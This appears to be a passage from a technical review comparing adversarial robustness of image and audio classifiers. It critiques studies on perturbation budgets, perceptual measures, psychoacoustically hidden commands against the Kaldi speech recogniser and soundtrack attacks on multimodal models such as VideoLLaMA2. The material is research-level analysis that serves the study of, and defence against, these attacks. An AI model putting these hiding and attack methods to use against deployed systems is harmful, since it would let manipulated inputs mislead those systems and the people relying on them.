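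Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks with the common ReLU activation, almost regardless of their design. The proof covers only untrained networks, so they tested trained ones too. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained networks of equal size on each version. With ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to attack, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

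### The resampling objection

Copying pixels adds no information, so it can't make the task itself harder. A tester could shrink the enlarged image back to 32 × 32 and run the original classifier. In the experiment, enough adversarial training with PGD had much the same effect, giving all four image sizes about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

A classifier with one input shows where the extra vulnerability comes from. Suppose its score is 2x, so an attacker who can change each input by at most ε can change the score by at most 2ε. If the input is copied, the classifier receives (x, x) and has two weights. The copies are always equal in clean data, so any two weights that add up to 2 give the same score, and ordinary training does not favor one pair over another. Weights of (1, 1) still limit the change to 2ε, but with weights of (5, −3), an attacker can change the score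 by 8ε by raising the first copy by ε and lowering the second by ε.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a general version of this for two-layer networks. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which real inputs vary, and the ambient dimension is the number of values in the file. A larger gap between them makes a network trained only on clean data more vulnerable to perturbations in directions along which real inputs never vary, but doesn't affect its accuracy on ordinary data.

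The same objection applies to sound. Converting a recording from 16,000 to 48,000 samples per second raises √d from 126 to 219 without adding speech. If the tester counts the network's inputs instead of the samples the attacker controls, √d is 63, because the log-mel spectrogram in the first section has 3,920 values. The theorem on untrained networks doesn't settle which count to use, because it doesn't cover a front end that takes logarithms.

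### Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

Some theorems concern every possible classifier instead of the ones that training happens to produce. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat each image as a point in a cube with one side per pixel value. Pick a class that the classifier assigns to at most half the cube, and draw a random image from that class. The classifier either gets the image wrong or can be fooled by a change with an L2 norm of at most ε, with probability at least

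$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form. U is the class's highest probability density in the cube. It equals 1 when the images are random noise spread evenly over the cube, and is larger when they cluster together.

For random noise and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. An L2 norm of 1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by only two thirds of a brightness level, so almost every random-noise image is very close to one that is misclassified. The theorem is much weaker for the L∞ norm. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing, even for random noise.

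Real images cluster tightly, which can make U enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. The estimates are rough because they first expanded each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, rotations, crops and similar changes. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the volume was about e^(−0.80d) at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.91d) at 96 × 96. U is at least the inverse of this volume. With the 32 × 32 figure, the theorem gives no guarantee until the attacker can change each pixel by about half its full range.

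Shafahi and colleagues also showed that dimension alone doesn't set the limit. They proved that if you enlarge MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, the L2 perturbation needed to defeat the best possible classifier grows by a factor of b. The L2 norm of the image grows by the same factor, so the SNR at which the best classifier fails doesn't change.

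This is because a classifier can first average each block. Averaging reduces the L2 norm of any perturbation by at least a factor of b, so the averaged perturbation is no larger than one the original classifier could withstand.

Shafahi and colleagues found that enlarging images of digits made classifiers with ordinary training far easier to fool. Adversarially trained classifiers tolerated perturbations twice as large each time the image doubled in width, as the theorem predicts. They then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 with CIFAR-10 images. The two inputs have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072) and both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute most of the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs.

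Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side rather than enlarging small ones. They trained 192 networks to recognise seeds, food or the program that had generated an image. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change needed fell as resolution rose, including for networks with defences.

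| Network for seed images, built on the CLIP image encoder | 64 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Adversarial training | 4.54 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.99 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the first row, the needed perturbation fell by 10 dB, from a root-mean-square size of 0.34 brightness levels at 64 pixels to 0.11 at 400. These perturbations are so small that saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase many of them.

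The larger pictures contain real extra detail, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of values either. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes the trend. Extra detail can also help a defender. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs, PGD training gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness on the originals than on the smaller versions.

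All of these experiments used images. They don't give a correction factor for comparing a photograph with a recording, because the effect of d depends on the training and on how much information the added values provide to the classifier. Dividing each budget by √d (126 for speech, 388 for images) would remove that factor from the linear score, but real classifiers don't necessarily follow the linear rule.

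### Masking in hearing and sight

Another approach is to compare how noticeable the perturbations are. A loud sound can make a fainter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency, an effect called masking. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises the level at which people begin to hear other tones near that frequency. MP3 compression uses thresholds measured in listening experiments to decide which parts of a recording it can store less precisely.

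Schönherr and colleagues used the same thresholds to hide an attack on Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser. They computed how much energy each frequency could gain in each short stretch of sound before a listener should notice, then passed gradients back to the waveform and kept the perturbation near or below those limits. Up to 98% of attacks produced the chosen transcription, and an attack on a ten-second recording took less than two minutes.

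In the first part of a listening test, people transcribed the attacked recordings. They understood the original words as well as they had before the attack, and nobody heard the attacker's phrase. In the second part, people rated the sound quality of different versions, and those made with the hearing thresholds scored much better. Only the second part is evidence of how noticeable the noise was, because a listener can miss the hidden phrase and still hear that the recording has changed.

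SNR does not account for masking. Noise under a loud vowel and noise in the pause after it can have the same energy, but the noise in the pause is much easier to hear. For example, Nafez and colleagues reported a hiss between words at 27 dB.

The thresholds also depend on the playback volume, which an attacker may not know. Schönherr and colleagues assumed a fixed level, with the strongest component of each recording at no more than 95 dB. If a listener turns the volume up, a perturbation computed to lie just below the threshold of hearing in a quiet passage could become audible.

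Texture can similarly hide changes to an image. Shafahi and colleagues show an attacked photograph of an ox in which the L∞ perturbation visibly distorts the smooth sky. When they restricted the attack to a small number of pixels, the changes fell in the grass, where the texture hid them. An L∞ budget allows the same maximum change at every pixel, regardless of the texture around it.

### Measures that try to imitate perception

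Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) is a common measure for images. It feeds the original and the altered picture through a trained image network and compares the network's internal activations:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l \odot \big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here φ_l gives the activations at layer l, H_l and W_l are the height and width of that layer, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its weight in w_l. Those weights come from people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looks closer to an original. LPIPS relies on the same kind of network that adversarial examples fool, so a perturbation can change the network's activations a lot while barely changing what a person sees.

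For sound, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, compared several measures with people's judgements. They made 18,000 pairs by altering ten-second music clips in six ways, including adding random noise, shifting the pitch by up to five semitones, changing the speed by up to 20%, and compressing the loudness range. Two hundred volunteers rated how similar each pair sounded. In a second test, volunteers heard an original with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original.

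The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the results of the second test. A value of 1 would mean the measure ranks the clips in the same order as people do.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CDPAM | Features from a network trained on speech judgements | 0.22 |
| SNR | Energy of the signal and the change | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | Output of a model of hearing | 0.31 |
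| Log-spectral distance | Logarithmic spectra | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance | Features from MERT, a music network | 0.44 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | MERT features adjusted by further training | 0.65 |

With the simple similarity ratings, the correlations were lower still, at 0.18 for SNR and 0.35 for the Fréchet audio distance.

The mix of changes included some that SNR measures poorly. Slowing a ten-second clip by 1% shifts its end by a tenth of a second, so the two waveforms no longer line up and the SNR is around −3 dB for much of the clip. Raising the pitch by five semitones gives a similar SNR, but is much easier to hear. SNR probably does better when every change is added noise, as in most waveform attacks.

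Liu and colleagues did not use gradients to compute any of the altered clips in the listening test, so the study doesn't show how well these measures rank real adversarial perturbations. Their own model also had an advantage because they trained it on the same six types of change.

### When 0 dB counts as low distortion

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It attacks video question-answering models by changing only the soundtrack. Each attack adds a single ten-second sound to every clip, repeating it where necessary. The abstract describes attacks with an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR above 0 dB as low in perceptual distortion.

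SI-SNR is a version of SNR that ignores changes in volume. If α is the scale at which the original x best fits the altered recording x′, then

$$\text{SI-SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|\alpha x\|_2^2}{\|x'-\alpha x\|_2^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{x'\cdot x}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

Both recordings have their mean subtracted first. Halving the amplitude of a recording gives an ordinary SNR of 6 dB but an infinite SI-SNR. When the perturbation is uncorrelated with the recording, the two measures are equal.

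At 0 dB, the perturbation has as much energy as the recording, about 500 times the relative energy in Nafez and colleagues' attacks at 27 dB. For an image with r = 0.5, an ordinary SNR of 0 dB would let an attacker change every pixel by 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture into plain grey.

The next table gives results for VideoLLaMA2, the main model in the study. The attack success rate is the share of correctly answered multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong after the attack. The last column converts the SI-SNR into a ratio of energies.

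| What the attack tried to change | Attack success rate (%) | LPIPS | SI-SNR (dB) | Perturbation energy ÷ signal energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the below together | 96.0 | 0.14 | −6.23 | 4.2 |
| Output of the audio encoder | 89.1 | 0.08 | −1.77 | 1.5 |
| Attention to the sound (raised) | 56.2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Attention to the video (lowered) | 18.7 | 0.07 | −1.02 | 1.3 |
| Attention in general (randomised) | 17.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
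| Internal activations | 15.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the right answer | 10.3 | 0.22 | −11.48 | 14 |

Only three of the seven attacks meet both limits, and the best of them succeeded 56.2% of the time. The attack with the 96% success rate used a sound with about four times the energy of the original soundtrack. The L∞ budgets, from 0.3 to 1.0, were also very large. For speech with r = 0.05, a perturbation with magnitude 0.3 at every sample would leave an SNR of about −16 dB.

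The low LPIPS values are hard to interpret. Hussain and colleagues treated log-mel spectrograms as pictures and gave them to an image network, but LPIPS is based on human judgements of photographs, which don't show how a value of 0.08 relates to what a listener hears. By default, the attack started from a recording of ringing bells. Listeners would very likely notice the bells, though they may still be able to follow the soundtrack, as Hussain and colleagues point out for structured sounds in general. A listening test could settle this, and playing ordinary bells at the same level would show how much of the attack's effect came from the optimisation.

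The study also tested the sounds on Whisper and concluded that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion. Its results only partly support this. The attack on the audio encoder raised Whisper's word error rate by 96 percentage points, while the combined attack raised it by 49 points, even though it distorted the sound more by both LPIPS and SI-SNR.

### Could detection thresholds provide a common unit?

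Instead of relying on a formula, a tester could ask how strong each perturbation must be before people notice it. The test is the same for sight and hearing. A person receives the original and the altered version in random order and has to pick the altered one. Guessing gives 50% correct answers. Psychologists convert the share of correct answers P into a sensitivity d′, using the normal distribution function Φ:

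$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

A common threshold is P = 75%, or d′ = 0.95. An image perturbation and a sound perturbation that both sit at this threshold are equally detectable to people, so the smallest perturbation that changes each classifier's output could be given as a fraction of the human threshold.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people detect the image perturbation at 4/255 and the speech perturbation at 0.002. Of the two classifiers from the rank reversal, the image classifier then fails at a quarter of the human threshold (−12 dB) and the speech classifier at half of it (−6 dB), so the image classifier is weaker. If people needed 0.008 to hear the speech perturbation, the speech classifier would fail at an eighth of the threshold (−18 dB) and would be weaker than the image classifier.

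The main difficulty is that the threshold depends on the perturbation's shape as well as its strength. Noise that follows the loud parts of speech is harder to hear than steady hiss. Attacks on different classifiers produce different shapes, and an attacker who knows about masking can also choose a shape with a high threshold. The tester would therefore have to measure thresholds for each attack or predict them with a model of perception.

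Schönherr and colleagues' method suggests how such a prediction could work for sound. With Δ for the spectrum of the perturbation and T for the hearing threshold at each time t and frequency k, both as energies, the size of the perturbation would be

$$\max_{t,k}\; 10\log_{10}\frac{\Delta_t[k]}{T_t[k]}.$$

This measure works like an L∞ norm in units of audibility, and a value below 0 dB means the model predicts no audible change. The sound thresholds come from experiments with simple test sounds, so a tester would still have to check the predictions on adversarial recordings. An image version would need visibility thresholds for patterns of different fineness and contrast.

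Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the test conditions. A viewer who can switch between two pictures on a bright screen notices more than one who sees a single picture briefly. Headphones, background noise and volume similarly affect what listeners notice. Travers and colleagues played each recording without its original, which makes a small change much harder to detect than when listeners can compare the two. Thresholds for images and sounds are comparable only if the tester fixes these conditions for both, and no viewing condition is obviously equivalent to a given listening condition.

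A detection threshold also measures only whether people notice a perturbation, which matters for an attacker who must avoid notice. People may easily detect a perturbation and still find the right answer obvious. For a classifier that should always agree with people, the more relevant limit is the point at which people start giving a different answer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images had already passed that point at 8/255, whereas Liao and colleagues' volunteers still transcribed the attacked speech with few errors. Having people label inputs attacked at several strengths would work as a test for both images and sounds.

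## What have studies that attack both images and sound shown?

Several research groups have attacked both images and sound in the same study, which removes some of the differences between separately published results. Such a study may show that a mechanism or defence works on both kinds of input, or that a model combining them relies more on one. Showing that one kind is inherently easier to attack is much harder, because the two tests must be equal in every other way.

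### The same attack on three encoders

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, come closest to a direct comparison. (This is a separate paper from the 2026 vocoder attack by Liao, Zhang and colleagues.) They tested ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, three related systems that turn photographs, sound and other inputs into vectors in one shared space. Each class k has a fixed vector c_k. The system chooses the class whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the input's vector φ(x):

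$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \cos\big(\phi(x),\, c_k\big).$$

They ran AutoAttack on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 recordings from ESC-50, with the same three L∞ budgets for both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Dataset | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBind | ImageNet | 82.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| UniBind | ESC-50 | 70.6 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| ImageBind | ImageNet | 73.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
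| ImageBind | ESC-50 | 57.1 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| LanguageBind | ImageNet | 75.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| LanguageBind | ESC-50 | 94.7 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

Accuracy under attack is higher on audio (ESC-50) than on images (ImageNet) in all nine comparisons, although the abstract calls audio "especially vulnerable". That description fits point clouds (three-dimensional shapes) better, since UniBind's accuracy on them fell from 71.8% to zero at the smallest attack budget.

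Some differences between ImageNet and ESC-50 are too large to be sampling error. For UniBind at 2/255, the gap is 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. But for LanguageBind at 8/255, the two figures represent only seven recordings and six photographs.

The ranking also depends on the dataset and the encoder. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, UniBind's accuracy at 2/255 was 0.6%, so accuracy can differ as much between two sets of photographs as between photographs and sound. On UCF-101, a set of human action videos, UniBind kept 20.3% accuracy at 2/255, compared with 7.7% on sound. LanguageBind showed the opposite pattern, with 0.4% on the videos and 10.9% on sound.

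The paper uses one formula for every kind of input and doesn't specify whether the audio budget applies to the waveform or the spectrogram. It may apply to the spectrogram, since the paper appears to use Square Attack unmodified. If the attack changes every waveform sample by 2/255, a recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.1 has an SNR of 22 dB. If it instead changes log energies by up to 2/255 after the front end has divided them by a standard deviation of, say, 4, the energy in each band can change by about 3%. These budgets aren't equivalent to each other or to 2/255 on a photograph.

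### Chance levels and floor effects

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 2% of the time on ESC-50, which has 50. Whether UniBind looks more robust on ImageNet or ESC-50 depends on which score is used.

| Score | ImageNet, 2/255 | ESC-50, 2/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 | ESC-50, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.0% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 4.8% | 10.9% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
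| Accuracy ÷ chance | 40 | 3.9 | 3 | 0.75 |

Dividing by chance reverses the ranking, but it isn't clearly the right correction, because an untargeted attack is designed to make every answer wrong and can push accuracy well below chance. On a set of thermal images with two classes, person and background, UniBind's accuracy fell to 8.9% at 2/255, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The number of classes also matters because an untargeted attack needs to reach only the nearest wrong class, and a task with more classes has more candidates. If the distances to the wrong classes were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest of 49 would be 0.02 away on average, and the nearest of 999 would be 0.001 away. Real classes aren't independent, so this exaggerates the effect, but the number of classes could still explain part of ImageNet's lower accuracy.

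The budgets were also too large to separate the classifiers well. If one classifier usually fails at 0.1/255 and another at 1/255, both score near zero at 2/255, even though fooling the second takes a perturbation ten times larger. Smaller budgets, or an attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation for each input, would show such differences.

### A study that found audio attacks comparable

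Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, used targeted perturbations to attack ImageBind, LanguageBind and a similar system, One-PEACE. Some of their attacks succeeded almost every time. In the classification test, the altered input had to match a chosen class whose exact text description the attacker didn't know. In the retrieval test, it had to be the top result for a text query that the attacker could only partly predict.

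One attack aims at a single guessed text and the other at the average of several. The table gives attack success rates in percent on XmediaNet, a collection that includes images, sound and text. The image column gives the range across the three systems.

| Test | Texts the attack aims at | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | One | 97.5–100 | 100 |
| Classification | Several | 98.8–100 | 100 |
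| Retrieval | One | 56.8–85.8 | 0.3 |
| Retrieval | Several | 85.1–96.8 | 65.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the audio attacks as about as effective as the image attacks. That is true of classification, but both kinds of attack have success rates at or near the maximum there, which could hide a large difference. In retrieval, the audio attacks were clearly less successful. The L∞ budget was 8/255, or 0.031, for images but only 0.01 for sound, which could account for some of the gap.

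The word "comparable" makes more sense when the results are compared with those for text. On another dataset, attacks that changed up to 10% of the words succeeded in only 26% to 37% of classification attempts. The paper attributes the better results for sound to the continuous values of audio, which an attack can adjust gradually.

### A defence that became stronger under larger attacks

Liao and colleagues also tried to make UniBind more robust. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small network, called a head, to correct its output for adversarial inputs. The next table gives accuracy in percent for a head trained with cross-entropy.

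| Dataset | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.8 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| ESC-50 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 48.3 |

The audio figures can't be true robust accuracies. Robust accuracy can't rise with the attack budget, and it can't exceed clean accuracy because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The apparent gain on sound at 4/255, from 3.2% without the head to 45.6% with it, therefore doesn't show that the defence works far better for sound than for photographs.

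A likely explanation is that the tests reused perturbations computed on the original encoder. According to the paper, the training examples came from attacks run in advance, and a head could learn to recognise the traces those attacks leave. An adaptive attack would compute new perturbations through the head. The paper also reports training on the full ESC-50 dataset because the dataset is small. If that means all 2,000 recordings, the training data included the test recordings.

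### Adding noise inside the network

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) asked whether a defence that works for images also works for sound. The defence adds random noise inside the network to imitate biological neurons, which respond slightly differently each time they receive the same stimulus. Earlier work had found that this made image networks more robust to attack.

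For images, the study compared four networks based on ResNet-50. One had ordinary training and another had adversarial training at 4/255. The other two replaced the first layers with a model of the brain's primary visual cortex and added noise to that model's output.

The audio networks identified which of 793 words a speaker said in the middle of a two-second recording. Their front end converted the recording into a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram that imitates the ear. It split the sound into 211 frequency bands, measured how the strength of each band changed over time, and raised these values to the power 0.3. Dapello and colleagues added noise to the resulting 211 × 390 array before passing it to a ResNet-50. Every step of the front end was differentiable, so they could attack the waveform directly.

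| Setting | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 793 words |
| Position of the noise | After a model of visual cortex | After a model of the ear |
| PGD steps | 64 | 32 |
| Step size | ε/8 | ε/5 |
| Gradients averaged per step for noisy networks | 8 | 8 |

In both cases, the noisy networks were more robust than the ordinary one. The researchers trained audio networks at several noise levels, and robustness rose with the noise up to a standard deviation of 0.125, then fell. At that level, the average cochleagram value was 1.1 times the noise's standard deviation. The best noisy network was slightly less accurate under attack than one trained adversarially with an L∞ budget of 0.001.

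Random noise can mask gradients, so Dapello and colleagues tested for masking. More PGD steps made the attacks stronger, as they should, and averaging more than eight gradients made no further difference. An audio network trained with noise but attacked and tested without it was also more robust than the ordinary network. The noise must therefore have changed what the network learned, as well as making its gradients harder to follow. The study didn't report a transfer or query-only attack on these networks, which would have been a useful check.

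To explain the effect, the researchers examined the networks' internal responses. Suppose one internal value averages 1 on clean input, with noise of standard deviation 0.125. If an attack raises the average to 1.02, an observer who sees a single noisy value can tell clean from attacked input only 53% of the time. If the attack raises it to 1.25, the observer is right 84% of the time. Small shifts in many values add up, so noise can hide only small perturbations.

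In both kinds of network, a linear classifier trained to separate clean from attacked responses showed more overlap between them at smaller perturbations. Adversarial training instead kept the responses to slightly altered inputs close together in the later layers. Too much noise also made different classes overlap, which explains why an intermediate level worked best.

These results support the idea that noise protects image and audio networks in similar ways. They don't show which kind of network is more robust, and Dapello and colleagues did not set out to test that. One of their image budgets, 1/1020, nearly equals the audio budget of 0.001 but is a much smaller change relative to the signal. The audio networks also trained on speech mixed with background noise, which the image networks did not.

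### Inputs that match only for the network

Adversarial examples show that a network is too sensitive to changes people ignore. A network can also miss changes that people find obvious. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for this fault in both image and audio networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same internal activations as a natural image or recording, although it may look or sound completely different. To make one, the researchers started from white noise x′ and used gradient descent to minimise

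$$\frac{\|\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_2},$$

where φ_l(x) gives the activations at layer l for the natural input x. The method uses the same gradient with respect to the input as an attack does, but has no perturbation budget. A metamer counted only if its activations matched far better than those of two random natural inputs and the network gave it the same class.

People classified metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. For metamers from two audio networks, they identified the words from a list of 793. They usually recognised metamers matched at early layers. Their accuracy on metamers matched at late layers was close to chance for images and very low for sound, although the networks still classified these metamers as the original class.

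Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of the insensitivity is therefore specific to each network. Feather and colleagues also found that a network's resistance to adversarial examples didn't reliably predict whether people could recognise its metamers. According to Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, the earlier results showed that adversarial training helped most but never closed the gap with people.

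Both kinds of network therefore have this fault. The experiment can't show which kind has it more severely, because choosing among 16 pictures is much easier than choosing among 793 words.

### The effect of the training algorithm

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared networks that differed only in how training updated their weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam and RMSProp also divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still change quickly.

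On seven image datasets, the three training methods gave similar clean accuracy, but the networks trained with SGD were more robust to random noise, L2 attacks and L∞ attacks. Each result was an average over three training runs. Ma and colleagues report that the results of an additional experiment on Speech Commands fit this pattern.

They attribute the difference to parts of the input that training hardly needs. In photographs, most of the energy is in coarse patterns, and removing some of the faint, fine patterns from the training images barely affects accuracy. The training data therefore barely constrains how the network uses these fine patterns.

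The update rule can affect how much each weight in a linear model changes. Suppose the model has two inputs, a strong component of size 1 and a faint one of size 0.01, the correct output is 1, and both weights start at zero. Ordinary gradient steps change the first weight 100 times as much as the second. Steps that use only the gradient's sign, a simplified form of Adam, change both equally.

| Update rule | Final weights | Output | Length of the weight vector |
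|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1.00, 0.01) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sign of the gradient | (0.99, 0.99) | 1 | 1.40 |

Both models are correct on the training example. A perturbation of L2 norm ε can change a model's output by at most ε times the L2 norm of its weight vector, so the second model is 40% more sensitive. Ma and colleagues derived a similar result for a linear model with three inputs. They also found that neural networks trained with Adam or RMSProp often had larger upper limits on how fast their outputs could change.

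The matching result on speech suggests that the training algorithm affects both kinds of classifier, though one audio dataset is limited evidence. A study comparing images and sound could therefore make its audio classifier look weaker just by training it with Adam and the image classifier with SGD.

### Models that see and hear

An audio-visual model receives images and sound from the same event, so an attack can change only one of them. Tian and Xu, for example, sharply lowered accuracy by perturbing only the waveform, and Hussain and colleagues changed models' answers by altering only the soundtrack.

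Such results combine two properties. A model may fail because the audio part is easy to disturb, or because the model gives the audio part most of the say in its answer. Suppose the lead of the correct class is a weighted sum of the lead in the sound branch, a, and the lead in the picture branch, v:

$$m = w_a a + w_v v.$$

Both branches have a lead of 1 on clean input. An attack lowers the sound branch's lead to −0.5 and the image branch's to −2, which is twice as large a drop. The table gives the combined lead m for two ways of weighting the branches. A negative m means a wrong answer.

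| Test | Sound 0.8, picture 0.2 | Sound 0.2, picture 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attack the sound | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Attack the picture | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Remove the sound (a = 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Remove the picture (v = 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the first weighting, only the attack on sound succeeds, although the image branch is easier to disturb. A tester who looked only at the attacks would wrongly conclude that sound was the more fragile input. Removing each input in turn shows how much the model relies on it, and attacking a separate classifier built on each branch measures how fragile that branch is by itself.

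Silence or a blank picture can cause errors in a model that has never received such input. Replacing the soundtrack with one from a different event avoids this problem but gives the model evidence for a wrong answer, so the tester should try both methods.

### What a claim about images or sound has to rule out

The studies of noise and optimisers compare each network with a modified version of itself on the same input. They can therefore show that a defence or training method works for both images and sound without a common unit for the two. Attacks on an audio-visual model can show which input matters more to that model. A claim that sound is inherently more vulnerable relies on comparing different classifiers on different inputs, so any other difference between the two tests could produce the same result.

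Chen and colleagues' 2021 survey compares research on speech and image recognition qualitatively, which doesn't remove this difficulty. They describe both as perceptual systems open to similar kinds of attack, but speech recognition as more complex. Complexity can make an attack harder to design without making the necessary perturbation larger. For example, the MFCC step at first discouraged researchers from trying gradient attacks, but Carlini and Wagner still carried them out.

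The table lists the main confounds, meaning other differences that could explain an apparent gap between images and sound.

| Confound | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dapello and colleagues compare objects with spoken words | One task may be harder even for people |
| Number of classes | Liao and colleagues use 1,000 for photographs and 50 for sounds | More classes give an attacker more wrong answers nearby |
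| Training data | Dapello and colleagues add background noise to speech only | Noise during training can itself improve robustness |
| Architecture and training | Ma and colleagues get different robustness from different optimisers | The choice of network or optimiser can be mistaken for an effect of the input |
| Budget | Zhang and colleagues allow 0.031 for images and 0.01 for sound | The numbers have different meanings for pixels and samples |
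| Place of the perturbation | Liao and colleagues don't specify it for sound | Changes to a spectrogram may match no recording |
| Attack strength | AutoAttack's settings come from tests on images | A poorly tuned attack makes a classifier look robust |

Using the same attack settings for images and sound controls for only some of the differences between them. For example, the same settings can produce a strong attack on photographs but a weak one on speech.

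### A controlled comparison

A better experiment would start with short videos in which either one frame or the soundtrack is enough to identify the event, such as a barking dog or a passing train. The image and audio classifiers would then have the same classes and learn from the same number of examples of the same events. The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Ask people to classify each frame without the sound and each soundtrack without the picture. Keep only the clips they get right both ways.
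2. Train image and audio networks of the same design and size, with the same optimiser, from several random starts. Repeat with a second design, and give the audio networks both log-mel and raw-waveform inputs.
3. Attack the original pixels and the original waveform, with gradients computed through the whole front end. For each clip that both networks classify correctly, find the smallest perturbation that changes each network's answer.
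4. Tune each attack separately. Add steps, restarts, other losses and a query-only attack until the perturbations stop getting smaller.
5. Add random noise of the same size as a control, and have people label the attacked inputs to check that the true class hasn't changed.
6. Measure the human detection threshold for each kind of perturbation under fixed viewing and listening conditions.

Because every clip supplies both a picture and a sound, the researchers could compare them in pairs. Let d be the smallest successful perturbation and T the detection threshold for a perturbation of that shape. For clip i, the comparison is

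$$R_i = \frac{d_i^{\text{image}}/T_i^{\text{image}}}{d_i^{\text{sound}}/T_i^{\text{sound}}}.$$

If the image classifier fails at 0.2 of the human threshold and the audio classifier at 0.5, then R is 0.4, and the image classifier is weaker on that clip by about 8 dB. The median R over all clips would be the main result. The researchers should also report whether the rankings by L∞ and by SNR with the mean removed give the same result.

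Studies that attack both images and sound would need to compare the gap between the two with the gaps between networks of the same kind. Subramanian and colleagues' four log-mel classifiers, for example, differed by up to 6 dB under DeepFool, although all did the same task. If images and sounds differed by only 3 dB, the choice of network could easily be the cause.

Some imbalance would remain, because a frame captures one instant while a soundtrack lasts several seconds. The researchers could vary the sound's length, the picture's resolution and the amount of background noise to see whether the ranking changes.

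A single task can't represent all images and sounds, however many clips it contains. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other material, such as spoken and handwritten digits, or recordings and photographs of birds. If neither kind of input were generally more vulnerable to attack, five independent tasks would all give the same ranking by chance 6.25% of the time. With six tasks, this falls to about 3.1%, below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.
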